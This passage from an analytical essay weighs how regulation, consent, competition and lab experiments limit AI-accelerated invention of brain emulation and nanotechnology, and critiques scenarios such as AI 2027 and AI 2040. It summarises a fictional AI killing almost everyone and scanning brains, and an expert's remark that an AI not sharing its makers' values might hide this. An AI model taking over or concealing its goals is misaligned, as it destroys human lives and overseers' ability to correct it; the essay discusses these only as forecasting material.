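The two months of follow-up were also partly a biological limit. Peter Marks, who ran the FDA's vaccine centre, said that harmful reactions such as Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves, tend to appear within six weeks to two months, according to RAPS's *Marks sheds more light on COVID-19 vaccine EUA*. But people still had to choose how much risk to accept. Krause and Gruber (2020), in *Emergency Use Authorization of Covid Vaccines*, justify the follow-up by noting that millions of healthy people would soon receive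 the vaccine. Some of the FDA's outside advisers thought two months was too short, according to the agency's slides (FDA, 2020).

Moderna's trial took 126 days to reach an application. If every volunteer had received a first dose on the opening day, the four weeks between doses and the required two months of follow-up would have taken about 89 days. Faster recruitment and paperwork could therefore have saved at most about 37 days without changing the follow-up rule. The rule itself added little delay. Pfizer, which was slightly ahead of Moderna, announced on 9 November that its vaccine worked and applied on 20 November, once it had the follow-up data.

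### Ordinary medicines

Most medicines take far longer. *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* cites an average of about 10.5 years from the first human trial to approval between 2011 and 2020. The three trial phases took 2.3, 3.6 and 3.3 years, and the regulatory process took the remaining 1.3. If AI cut the regulatory process to zero, the total would fall only to 9.2 years.

Regulators have more influence through the evidence they demand. *Use of Expedited Regulatory Programs and Clinical Development Times* examined 340 new treatments that the FDA approved between 2015 and 2022. Clinical development took a median of 7.2 years for treatments that used none of the agency's faster programmes and 4.9 years for those with "accelerated approval". Accelerated approval lets a company rely on an early sign of benefit, such as a shrinking tumour, instead of waiting to see whether patients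 live longer. The comparison probably overstates how much time the programme saves, since the faster group may have included drugs that were easier to test.

Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine went from first volunteer to authorisation in nine months. Governments paid for factories before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, companies overlapped steps they would normally do in sequence, and regulators reviewed the data as they arrived. A government could do the same for another urgent project. But the trials also finished quickly because the disease was spreading fast, and governments can't reproduce that advantage when testing a drug for a rare or slow-developing illness.

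These timelines would matter for brain emulation if the method required treating people while they were alive. For example, E11 Bio's barcodes require a virus that would count as gene therapy in a person, so regulators would expect safety trials, which could take years, before the first human prototype. A method that adds all its labels after death would avoid these trials.

### Consent to a scan that destroys the brain

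No legislature appears to have written a law on whole-brain emulation, so existing rules on death, donation and research would apply. The simplest source of a brain is someone who donated their body to science, which American states allow under versions of the Uniform Anatomical Gift Act. The federal rules that protect research volunteers cover only living people, so a laboratory could probably scan a donated brain without any new law.

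A donated brain has usually begun to deteriorate, since many people have poor circulation for hours before they die. The best preservation would start while the heart was still beating, but pumping fixative through a living person's brain would kill them. In most countries that would be homicide even if the person had asked for it.

Assisted dying offers a possible compromise. In Canada and the Netherlands, a doctor may give lethal drugs to a patient who meets strict conditions, and surgeons may then remove organs for transplant, usually after waiting about five minutes to confirm that the heart has stopped permanently. Technicians could preserve a brain on a similar schedule. It is an open question whether a five-minute delay would lose anything that an emulation needs. The conditions for assisted dying would also exclude healthy people.

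In 2018 Nectome, a start-up whose co-founder had helped develop the prize-winning method for preserving a pig's brain, said it hoped to offer preservation to terminally ill people under California's assisted-dying law. After criticism from neuroscientists, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ended its collaboration with the company. MIT explained that nobody knew whether any method preserved all the molecules involved in memory. Losing a respected partner set the plan back without any action by a regulator.

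Consent to brain emulation is harder to define than consent to ordinary body donation. A competent adult can agree to the destruction of their brain after death, but nobody can yet tell them what being an early, faulty emulation would be like. Under American donation laws, relatives can often give a body to research if the dead person never refused. Applied literally, these laws would let a family authorise the emulation of someone who had never heard of the idea. A volunteer in a normal study can withdraw at any time, but an emulation that wanted to stop would need its operators to switch it off.

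The problem begins with animal emulations, before anyone scans a person. Laws on animal experiments protect living animals, so a simulated mouse has no protection, even if it can suffer. Sandberg, who co-wrote the 2008 roadmap, has proposed that researchers assume an emulation has the same mental properties as the original animal or person and treat it accordingly. A laboratory that followed this principle would have to justify every painful test on a simulated mouse. This might slow its work, though it could also simulate an anaesthetic.

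### The status of an emulated person

Someone whose brain a laboratory has sliced up is legally dead. Their property passes to their heirs and their marriage ends. The emulation would be software and data, which somebody would own. It is unsettled whether the owner could delete it, make a thousand copies or put it to work without pay, and which copy, if any, could claim the dead person's name. Idaho and Utah have passed laws that deny legal personhood to AI, but their legislators weren't thinking of emulated people, and a court might have to decide whether the laws apply to emulations.

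This uncertainty should delay wide use much more than a prototype. A careful person would want to know what rights they would have as an emulation before giving up their body, and parliaments and courts could take years to settle those rights. Some projects might move faster without them, because a company that could legally copy an emulated engineer a million times would have a strong commercial reason to build the first one. That reason would be weaker if AI could already do the engineer's work, as is assumed here.

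### Rules for nanotechnology

Existing rules on nanotechnology mostly deal with the health effects of very small particles. Since 2020, companies that sell such particles in the EU have had to describe their size, shape and surface. In the United States, a manufacturer must normally notify the Environmental Protection Agency at least 90 days before it starts making a new chemical substance, but small amounts made only for research are exempt. The agency could apply this rule to many products of a molecular factory, but the rule would not delay a laboratory building the first such factory.

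Proposals for stricter rules concentrate on machines that copy themselves. The Foresight Institute recommends, in voluntary guidelines, that such machines be unable to multiply in nature. Designers could make the machines depend on an artificial fuel or ingredient that exists only in the factory. They could also prevent evolution by storing the machines' instructions in a form that any copying error would make unusable. In 2004 Drexler and Phoenix argued that manufacturing doesn't need self-copying machines that move freely, since machines fixed inside a factory could build more factories.

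Requiring self-replicating devices to receive their instructions from an outside computer would add little delay, because a device that doesn't carry its instructions has fewer atoms to copy. Proving to an inspector that a design could never replicate outdoors would take longer, especially if the proof required experiments.

People can also choose not to develop a technology. In 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, called for people to give up self-copying nanotechnology altogether. Biologists have more practical experience of restraint. In July 1974 leading researchers asked their colleagues to pause certain experiments that combined DNA from different species. Seven months later, a conference at Asilomar in California replaced most of the pause with safety rules. In December 2024 a group of scientists recommended that nobody create "mirror" bacteria, made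 of molecules that are mirror images of the natural ones, because immune systems might fail to recognise them. Such bacteria were probably at least ten years away at the time. If AI shortens the time between an idea and a working organism or machine, people will have less time to reach agreements like these.

### The case that institutions set the pace

Narayanan and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor make the best-known argument that institutions would keep change slow, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing products that use them, and the adoption of those products by people and firms. They argue that each stage has its own speed limit, so even unlimited progress in AI methods would change the economy only over decades.

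Safety is one of the limits. Narayanan and Kapoor collected about 50 systems that use statistics to make decisions about individuals, for example by predicting who might commit a crime, and found that most relied on decades-old techniques. More complex models are harder to check. The health software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it had partly been predicting what doctors already knew.

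Organisations also need time to change. Factory owners gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first power station. They gained more once they had rearranged whole factories around production lines and retrained their workers, which took a lot of trial and error.

Both of these points concern adoption, but Narayanan and Kapoor also make one about invention. New knowledge about people often requires experiments on people, and they think societies probably will not, and should not, let AI developers expand such experiments rapidly. An AI program learned chess in hours by playing against itself, while self-driving cars, which needed safe road tests, took over two decades to improve. This reasoning applies well to human brain emulation, but only weakly to a machine that places carbon atoms on silicon in a sealed chamber.

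*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* says that regulation often keeps the real bottlenecks in place. American air traffic control still depends on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the drawbacks are obvious to everyone. The paper also presents its view as partly a recommendation that many limits on AI's power should remain outside the AI, where it can't remove them by improving its own design. A footnote concedes that the view is more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself. The paper doesn't try to describe the world after that, so its examples are weaker evidence about the years after AI matches top experts than about the years before.

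### Whether AI could speed up approvals

AI could do much of the work of getting permission. It could write an application in minutes, check it against every regulation, and help officials read it the same day. Even human officials can work much faster when a decision is urgent. The FDA took 18 days to authorise Moderna's vaccine, but normally allows six to ten months to review a new drug.

The rest of the process is less flexible. Officials may need a year of measurements to see how a site affects groundwater in every season. American agencies usually give the public 30 to 60 days to comment on a proposed rule, and opponents can go to court afterwards. AI could also help opponents find legal objections they would have missed. It could flood an agency with applications too, since each would cost almost nothing to prepare.

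Texas had such a flood of requests in 2026, mostly because of AI's demand for electricity. By August, companies had asked the state's main grid for 474 gigawatts of new connections, about 90% of it for data centres, according to National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). The grid's highest demand in 2023 was about 85 gigawatts. On 3 August, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre that wanted to connect. Approvals would stop until the audit was finished, according to Cobler's *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them* (2026). Developers had to disclose their water use, power sources, subsidies and owners.

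The pause had large gaps. KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026) estimated that the order could delay about 300 large data centres but did not cover many other projects. National Law Review noted that it might not apply to projects with their own power plants or those in the roughly 50 counties beyond the main grid. Abbott closed some of these gaps on 21 September by telling the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing permits to any data centre (FOX 26 Houston, *Gov. Abbott orders pause for all data centers*).

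KXXV's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* (2026) reported that the regulator resumed its reviews in mid-November, about eight weeks after stopping them and three and a half months after the first order. FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* adds that SpaceX soon received an air pollution permit for a $24 billion data centre, and that the state had still not published the audit's findings. By then Abbott had lost an election to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised an immediate moratorium until legislators wrote stricter rules.

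A few months' delay is short compared with the years it takes to build a power plant, but the case suggests that governments may not clear the way for AI. Abbott had welcomed the industry, yet residents' complaints about noise, water and electricity bills still became an election issue, and faster paperwork would not have resolved them. An industrial explosion would put factories and power plants near far more people, so opposition could grow as fast as construction.

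### Rivalry between firms and states

Competition is the main reason to doubt that restraint would last. Suppose several countries could each build a forbidden machine, and each has a probability q of going ahead in any year, regardless of what the others do. The chance that all n of them hold back for t years is

(1 − q)^(n × t)

If q, each country's yearly chance of abandoning restraint, is 5%, a single country has about a 60% chance of holding back for ten years. The chance that five countries all do so is less than 8%. These probabilities are only illustrative, and the countries' decisions would not be independent. A treaty with inspections could lower q for all of them, while the suspicion that one was cheating could raise it for the rest.

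Forethought's researchers think the gains from an industrial explosion could be very large. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian states might have an advantage in one, and whether a country with twice its rival's output could gain a 30-year lead in technology, enough for military dominance. A government that believed such a lead was possible might waive environmental reviews or secretly fund dangerous research. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, oliviahelens argues that the West must not slow its defences while its adversaries speed up their weapons. Governments also waive regulations in the scenario *AI 2027*, although in *AI 2040* they agree on a treaty.

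Narayanan and Kapoor reply that races to cut corners on safety are old and manageable. Steamboat, meatpacking and aircraft companies all competed this way until regulators made them pay for the harm they caused. Among makers of self-driving cars, the cautious Waymo did better than Cruise, which lost its licence. Narayanan and Kapoor expect less of a race between countries, because accidents mostly hurt the country that allows them. States raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power stations, and accidents at power stations turned many voters against them.

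But their analysis explicitly leaves out military AI, and nanotechnology would have military uses. A factory that could double its own equipment in hours would be valuable to any army, so the history of nuclear weapons seems a better guide than the history of nuclear power. For brain emulation, human cloning is a closer precedent. Nobody has credibly reported a cloned person in the thirty years since Dolly the sheep was born, and the countries that ban cloning have lost little by doing so. One scientist can still break such a norm, as He Jiankui did in China in 2018 when he announced the birth of gene-edited babies. A court sent him to prison, and few have openly tried to follow him.

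Enforcement also depends on whether a project needs something inspectors can find. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan explain that limits on nuclear weapons were partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium. They expect attempts to restrict AI to keep weakening, since rivals can match the leading systems within months. If so, AI-written designs for new technologies would probably spread almost as quickly, and inspectors would have to look for equipment rather than the designs.

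By that standard, human brain emulation would be fairly easy to stop, because davidad's plan would need hundreds of thousands of microscopes or hundreds of synchrotron beams. Nanotechnology would be much harder at the prototype stage, because experiments like those in Ottawa need only one microscope and a small team. Inspectors might have a better chance later, once a working factory drew gigawatts of power.

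## How scenario writers set the pace of invention

Scenario writers, unlike most forecasters, can't just say that a technology will follow "soon after" advanced AI. They have to choose a year, and the year they choose implies a view about what limits invention.

Kokotajlo and colleagues published the best-known scenario, *AI 2027*, on 3 April 2025. They started from the present and repeatedly asked what would happen next until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and started again, many times. The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company. By November 2027 its AI, Agent-5, far surpasses people at AI research and can quickly teach itself to outdo experts in other fields. By mid-2028 it far exceeds the best humans in every field.

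Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of AI research is now the end of 2028, according to the summary of his interview with Luisa Rodriguez, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026). A later start would delay the whole scenario but would not change the time between the AI's arrival and the inventions that follow.

### The physical limits in *AI 2027*

During the first half of 2028, a century passes inside the Agent-5 collective, which implies that each copy thinks about 200 times as fast as a person. If there were still 400,000 copies, as there were the previous November, they would do 40 million years of thinking in those six months. In the ending where the race between America and China continues, events outside the data centres move much more slowly.

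| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| Mid-2028 | New medicines appear every week but wait for approval |
| End of 2028 | Factories make a million robots a month |
| 2029 | Armies have insect-sized drones, and doctors can cure most diseases |
| Early 2030 | Robots and factories fill their zones and large parts of the ocean |
| Mid-2030 | The AI kills almost everyone, and robots scan the victims' brains |
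| 2035 | Trillions of tonnes of planetary material orbit the sun as satellites |

In the scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, new medicines pass through the FDA at a speed that is unprecedented but "still excruciatingly slow". Factories avoid this delay because America and China, each fearing the other's new weapons, create special economic zones where the government waives most rules and AI plans production. Regulators therefore hardly delay work that serves the arms race, and a nanotechnology laboratory inside a zone would have few permits to wait for.

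The main limit on production is how fast robots and factories can make more of themselves. At first, people do the building, following detailed instructions that the AI gives them through their phones and augmented-reality glasses. Although manufacturers worldwide installed only about 540,000 industrial robots in all of 2024, a million robots a month is a modest output for an AI that has just had the equivalent of a century to think.

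Kokotajlo and colleagues explain the figure in a box on robot doubling times. They compare the change to the Second World War, when car factories switched to making tanks and aircraft. As reference points for later growth, they note that the human economy doubles about every 20 years, a car factory makes its own weight in cars in less than a year, plants and insects can double in weeks, and bacteria can double in hours. They settle on an initial doubling time of about a year for the zones, or somewhat less because the zones can buy materials from the rest of the economy. Over a few years, growth in the story becomes about 1.5 orders of magnitude faster, or roughly 32 times, which would shorten a 20-year doubling time to 7.6 months.

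The car factory example is a weak argument for a one-year doubling time, because a car factory buys its steel, glass and electronics from other firms and makes cars rather than presses and assembly lines. Binder gives the figure better support, having reached a similar one from tables that include the suppliers. Kokotajlo and colleagues say that they basically agree with Forethought's estimate, so their estimate is not independent of it.

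In their fastest case, Kokotajlo and colleagues imagine something like an indigestible alga that doubles twice a day and covers the oceans in two months. Some real algae grow that fast in good conditions, but their blooms usually stop when a nutrient runs out. The imagined alga would also have to supply floating factories that make rockets. Kokotajlo and colleagues say only that this might eventually be possible. They compare their task to that of the steam engine's inventors being asked how quickly a modern car factory could produce its own weight in cars.

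### From a million robots a month to brain scans

The events of 2030 require much faster growth than the box gives for 2028. If robot production doubled every year from the end of 2028, the zones would make about 32 million more robots by mid-2030. If it doubled every 7.6 months, they would make about 46 million, or one for every 180 people. Even 46 million robots seems far too few to fill large parts of the ocean and then cover the prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. To make one robot per person by mid-2030, production would have to double about every six and a half weeks from the end of 2028.

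Counting robots understates the growth somewhat, since fixed machines do much of the work in an automated factory. Even so, the zones would have to go from doubling as fast as car factories to doubling as fast as insects within about 18 months. The date of the takeover depends on this speed-up more than on anything else in the physical part of the story. Energy is a further obstacle, since Binder estimates in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* that its supply would take about four years to double with present techniques. Agent-5 would need better techniques and would have to put them into mass production almost immediately.

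The brain scans come about two years after the AI surpasses people in every field. The story doesn't describe the scanner's development. At a resolution of 10 nanometres, one of today's electron microscopes would take about 1.2 million years to scan one human brain, so scanning a million brains in a year would take more than a trillion microscopes. The robots must therefore have a completely different kind of scanner. Most of the victims also die within hours, all over the world, and brain tissue begins to deteriorate within minutes of death, so the robots would have to reach each body very quickly or reconstruct what had decayed.

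Even if all of this worked, the result would fall short of whole-brain emulation. The robots store the scans "for future study or revival", and nobody in the story runs one. The mid-2030 date is therefore only for scanning brains, and modelling them and checking the models would come later.

Kokotajlo and colleagues think AI progress during 2027 could plausibly be up to about five times slower or faster than in the story. They do not apply that margin to later inventions, which are harder to predict. If it did apply to the two years between superintelligence and the brain scans, that gap could be anywhere from five months to ten years.

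### The slowdown ending

In the scenario's second ending, OpenBrain stops using the suspect AI and builds safer ones. These become superintelligent in the spring of 2028, only a few months after Agent-5 appears in the race ending. By 2029 robots are common, and people have fusion power, quantum computers and cures for many diseases.

The two endings differ greatly in who survives but much less in when technologies arrive. Both have widespread robots and transformed medicine by the end of 2029. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the second ending to explore how people might stay in control, starting from the same premises, so comparing the endings reveals little about physical limits. A second version would be more useful for studying those limits if it kept the AI the same and made the number of robots double every five years, or required 50 rounds of experiments before anyone could scan a brain.

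Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, made a different criticism of the pace in July 2025. He argued that the scenario gives one AI tremendous powers while everyone else's abilities stay roughly where they are. If doctors can cure most diseases by 2029, he reasoned, people should also have much better ways to detect and block an engineered virus. In the story, the same AI by then advises governments and runs their defences, so nobody independent is left to build the protection. This is only a partial answer because it concerns political control. Buterin's point can still be used to test any timeline, since a writer who lets one difficult technology arrive in two years needs a reason for others of similar difficulty to take longer.

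### A planned delay in *AI 2040*

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario meant as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the American and Chinese governments deliberately slow AI down, so that superintelligence, which would otherwise have arrived in 2030, is delayed until 2040.

Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027* and contributed some of the new text, explains the plan in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), where he speaks only for himself. The two countries take joint control of the supply of AI chips and trace an estimated 98.5% of existing ones. Each country moves its chips to data centres that the other can inspect. Both then raise a shared limit on AI ability at the same rate, stopping in the mid-2030s at about the level of the best human experts. Billions of these AIs spend the following years working on how to make more capable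 AI safe, and on most other problems.

Meanwhile, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the economy is growing by about 85% a year by 2032–33, doubling every 13 or 14 months. Countries limit themselves to one doubling a year by issuing tradable permits for new computing power. A reader of the announcement quotes a footnote in which the average person's real wealth rises about 200-fold during the 2030s, or one doubling every 1.3 years.

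In this scenario, an agreement between countries limits the pace of invention. The countries have a reason to want one because differences in growth would quickly change their relative size. Alexander points out that if America grew by 150% a year and China by 100%, America's economy would grow about ninefold relative to China's in ten years. The agreement therefore confines AI-assisted growth to zones that all sides can monitor. But the day after the scenario came out, a member of AI Futures Project acknowledged in *Plan A*, a list of suggestions for further work, that many details were unfinished, including the cap on robots. Officials can compare chips by the number of calculations they perform, but AI Futures Project knows of no natural measure for robots, which may be anything from a crane to a mechanical hand. It also describes its economic model as "relatively scrappy" and names Binder's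 series as the best analysis of robot doubling times it has found.

### Nanotechnology and emulation under the plan

Alexander mentions nanotechnology twice. He writes that special zones would keep a 200-storey "nano-assembly plant" out of people's backyards, and he describes the world's choice as nanobots eating the solar system in 2033 or cancer cures in 2035. 2033 is three years after superintelligence would have arrived without a treaty. The contrast is rhetorical and he does not derive either year, so 2033 is better read as a sign of how fast people in this group expect change to come than as an estimate.

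Under the plan, between the mid-2030s and 2040 the world would have billions of top-expert AIs, no superintelligence, and an economy growing faster than any in history. If top-expert AI is enough to develop a molecular factory within a few years, the factory should appear before superintelligence does, unless the governments forbid it. If it has not appeared by 2040, either expert-level ability was not enough or the work needed more rounds of experiments than could be done in five years.

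Superintelligence would also start with far more equipment than in *AI 2027*. In an economy 200 times as large as today's, davidad's 600,000 microscopes would cost about 0.002% of a year's output. Most of the delay from equipment shortages would be over by 2040, so the first emulation should follow superintelligence sooner than if superintelligence had arrived in 2030.

Under "Plan S", one of the alternatives, governments halt all progress at the frontier of AI for at least a few years. AI Futures Project lists the existence of uploaded humans as one possible condition for resuming it. Presumably, fast emulated people could help control the AI that came later. Emulation would then have to come before superintelligence, the reverse of the usual order, and researchers would have to develop it with whatever AI existed at the time of the halt. Estimates that assume help from superintelligence,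 including the two years in *AI 2027*, would not apply.

### How long Kokotajlo expects alignment to take

Kokotajlo gives a more careful estimate for another invention that doesn't exist yet, a reliable way to make AI share human values. The purpose of the ten-year delay is to solve this "alignment problem". He tells Rodriguez that a billion trustworthy AIs, each thinking at 100 times human speed, could plausibly solve it in "a few years". Three years of that would be 300 billion years of thought at human speed. He thinks a decade would probably be too short with only human researchers.

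Alignment research happens mostly on computers and doesn't require growing tissue or building microscopes, yet he still allows years for it. He expects researchers to stop several times, reassess, and perhaps repeat a training run with a different design. Some failures would also stay hidden until it was too late to correct them, because a capable AI that did not share its makers' values might conceal this.

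Only part of this applies to nanotechnology. A tool molecule cannot deceive the people testing it, so a failed reaction is easier to detect. But people building a machine that nobody has built before would need to stop and start again at least as much. If Kokotajlo is right that alignment would take a few years, that is a reason to doubt that a molecular factory would take only one, since its tests also take place in a laboratory.

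AI Futures Project also estimates how much equipment matters to AI research itself. Its best guess is that a tenfold cut in the computing power used for research would make an intelligence explosion six times slower, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 3.5 and 8. If the relationship held at every scale, then

speed = computing power^0.78

since 10^0.78 is about 6. A hundredfold cut would make progress 36 times slower. Computing power pays both for running AI researchers and for their experiments, so the estimate does not separate a shortage of thinking from a shortage of tests. It does suggest that superhuman researchers would still depend heavily on equipment, even in the field where experiments are easiest to speed up.

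### Objections to the plan

In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that a scenario cannot test a policy if it assumes the political change that the policy needs. He reports that individual authors give Plan A a 3–15% chance, while the summary of Kokotajlo's interview gives 5–20%. He also cites the authors' estimate of a roughly 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years. Combined with the 3–15% range, this implies a roughly 2–8% chance that governments reach the agreement and keep it working for a decade.

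The plan's proponents would not dispute much of this, since they call it the least bad plan they know of. But the year 2040 is therefore a goal rather than a prediction, which matters to anyone estimating when later inventions would arrive. If the agreement failed in 2036, superintelligence might follow within months. Tom Davidson calls the accumulated computing power "dry tinder" that developers could quickly redirect to AI research. Kokotajlo agrees that a broken deal could leave ten or even a hundred times as much computing power as there was at the start. He proposes destroying the new data centres if the deal breaks down, using switches held by the rival country or by placing the centres in third countries. That would leave the robots, factories and power stations of the 2030s intact, and they would help whoever then tried to build new technologies.

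Other critics worry that someone will discover a learning method efficient enough to run on ordinary hardware, beyond the reach of inspectors. Supporters of the plan reply that most algorithmic improvements depend on a lot of computing power, and that the plan also tries to slow algorithm research.

### A century in a decade

Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* claims that AI could fit a century of technological progress into less than ten years. The claim is based on a quantitative estimate rather than a story. Its main input is that AI research effort grows 25-fold each year once it equals human research effort. A simplified calculation shows how much delay the claim allows.

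Take one year of today's human research as the unit. If human effort grew by 4% a year, the next century of it would add up to about 1,300 units. AI effort that began at one unit a year and grew 25-fold annually would reach the same total after t years, where

(25^t − 1) / ln 25 = 1,300

The solution is about 2.6 years. This treats a thousand researchers working for one year as equal to one researcher working for a thousand years, which overstates what the thousand would achieve, because they would duplicate one another's work and wait for one another's results. If a hundredfold increase in effort speeds up progress only tenfold, the answer rises to about 3.9 years.

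A decade therefore leaves several years for growth to slow down and for experiments to finish. But by Amdahl's law, a field could make a century of progress in ten years only if waits that AI could not shorten took up no more than a tenth of the original time. If they took up a fifth, the field would need at least 20 years. The claim about the average could be true even if the forecasts for brain emulation were wrong, and vice versa.

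Amodei estimates that biology will make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. This is a similar speed-up, but he reaches it by a different method, reasoning from past discoveries and the length of trials. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but both estimates are measured in years of ordinary progress, and neither includes how many of those years brain emulation would take.

### Forecasts for the technologies themselves

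Other forecasters have tried to estimate that number for emulation. In their 2008 roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom thought human emulation should be possible before the middle of the century if modelling neurons' electrical behaviour captured enough detail. Sandberg later ran a simulation with thousands of random combinations of assumptions about computing, scanning and neuroscience. It gave emulation a roughly even chance of arriving by about 2060, assuming it arrives at all. The inventor Ray Kurzweil was more optimistic in 2005, when he called the end of the 2030s a conservative date for uploading.

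Sandberg's date does not assume that AI does the research, so it can serve as a measure of the work remaining. From 2026, it leaves about 34 years. At ten times the normal speed, the work would take 3.4 years. To finish in two years, AI would have to make the work 17 times as fast, and the steps it could not shorten would have to make up less than 6% of the total. To finish in one year, the work would have to go 34 times as fast, with those steps making up less than 3%. This would be hard to achieve because much of the work consists of scanning tissue and comparing models with living animals.

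Scenario writers have less evidence about the pace of nanotechnology. Open Philanthropy collected opinions that ranged from a decade upwards, but it did so before AI could design proteins and before the experiments in Ottawa.

| Forecast | AI assumed | Main limit on the pace | Basis of the numbers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, race ending | Superintelligence by mid-2028 | Doubling time of robots and factories | Reference points and judgement | Brain scans in mid-2030 |
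| Astral Codex Ten, without a treaty | Superintelligence in 2030 | Not stated | Judgement | Nanobots in 2033 |
| AI Futures Project, with a treaty | Top-expert AI in the mid-2030s | Agreed caps on AI and growth | A simple economic model | Superintelligence in 2040 |
| Forethought | AI effort equal to people's, then growing 25-fold a year | Experiments and human decisions | Trends in computing and algorithms | A century of progress in under ten years |
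| Amodei | Millions of AIs smarter than Nobel Prize winners | Experiments, trials and society | Past discoveries and judgement | 50–100 years of biology in 5–10 years, uploading later |
| Cotra | A vast population of superhuman AIs | Shortage of able researchers, which AI removes | Judgement | Nanotechnology in a year or two |
| Sandberg | None | Computing, scanning and neuroscience | Random simulation | Emulation by about 2060 |

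Each result depends most on one assumption. The 2030 date for brain scans depends on how soon robots start to double in weeks. Alexander's 2033 date depends on the gap he assumes between superintelligence and nanobots, and he gives no reason for its length. The 2040 date depends on the treaty surviving. Forethought's result depends on whether experiments can keep pace with research effort, and Amodei's on how many trials must be run one after another. Cotra's estimate of a year or two would become much longer if something other than a shortage of able researchers turned out to be the main limit.

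Forecasts of when brain emulation would arrive without AI depend heavily on how much detail a brain model needs. The roadmap's lowest and highest estimates of the computing power required differ by a factor of ten million. If computing power doubled every two years, getting from the lowest to the highest would take 46 years.

### A procedure for making better estimates

Nearly all of these dates rest on judgement, where a study of the particular technology could have helped. Epoch AI's essay proposes exploratory engineering, which would define the technology, fix the assumptions about AI, and estimate the time or resources needed. One example is to estimate how much sooner a large number of AIs with human abilities could produce nanotechnology if they worked at human speed, and how the answer would change if they worked a hundred times faster. The essay models this approach on Binder's solar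 power system, but suggests that future studies focus more on the AI and vary the assumptions.

Such a study would be full of invented numbers, but a forecast of "a year or two" depends on the same numbers without stating them. Stating them lets a chemist dispute the length of one experiment without needing an opinion about superintelligence. A detailed plan for a dangerous technology might also help someone build it. Researchers could reduce this risk by publishing how long each step would take but not how to do it.

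A harder problem is that nobody can list every step needed to build a technology that does not exist. Attempts at such exploratory engineering have had mixed results. Charles Babbage designed a mechanical calculator, Difference Engine No. 2, in the late 1840s but never built it. The Science Museum in London completed its calculating section in 1991, to tolerances that Victorian engineers could have achieved, and it worked. Babbage's design was sound, but he had lacked money and support.

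In 1955, John Lawson correctly calculated how hot and dense a fuel must be, and for how long, for fusion to release more energy than it consumes. That same year, the physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that people would learn to control fusion within two decades. A laboratory in California first got more energy out of a fuel capsule than its lasers had delivered to it in 2022, and the lasers still used far more electricity than the fusion released. Lawson's calculation gave little indication of how many unexpected ways the hot fuel could escape.

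Richard Feynman's 1959 talk on very small machines had mixed results. He offered a prize for an electric motor less than half a millimetre across, and an engineer won it the next year with ordinary tools and a microscope. His prize for shrinking a page of text 25,000-fold went unclaimed until 1985. Nobody has carried out his proposal to have mechanical hands build smaller hands, which would build still smaller ones, and so on. Gerard O'Neill's 1974 designs for cities in space fared worse. He thought the first, for 10,000 people, could be ready by 1988, but launches never became nearly as cheap as he had hoped.

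These cases are too few and too famous to give a success rate. They do suggest that people can calculate whether something can work more reliably than they can predict when it will. Stating the AI assumptions would remove one source of error, since nobody would have to guess how many talented people would join the project, but it would not prevent errors like Bhabha's.

### The procedure applied to a nanotechnology prototype

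In this scenario, a first working prototype is a machine based on the Ottawa microscopes. It makes one loose, three-dimensional part in 10,000 operations and does not copy itself. Top-expert AIs are plentiful, and robots can do the work of skilled technicians.

The project needs new tool molecules, which it develops in successive rounds. Each round takes three months of thinking at human speed and one month to make and test a molecule. Meanwhile, suppliers take a year to deliver 100 microscopes. To show that fewer than one operation in 100,000 fails, the microscopes must complete about 300,000 operations between them without an error. At ten minutes per operation, this takes three weeks. One microscope then takes 69 days to build the part, with about a 90% chance of success if one operation in 100,000 fails.

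| Speed of thinking and laboratory time per round | 10 rounds | 30 rounds | 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human speed, one month | 3.6 years | 10.3 years | 33.6 years |
| 100 times human speed, one month | 1.3 years | 2.8 years | 8.8 years |
| 100 times human speed, one week | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 2.4 years |

All the durations are guesses, apart from the arithmetic on errors and building time. With ten rounds, the wait for microscopes sets the pace once the AI thinks quickly, so faster chemistry saves no time, but with a hundred rounds the same improvement in chemistry saves more than six years. Cotra's year or two for a prototype is possible in this calculation only if there are few rounds or the laboratory is very fast.

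The number of rounds is also the easiest guess to improve. The company in Ottawa presumably has records of how many versions of each tool molecule its chemists tried before one worked, and how long each version took, but its papers mostly report the tools that succeeded. Counting the failed versions would narrow the range in the table more than another estimate of how fast AI will think.
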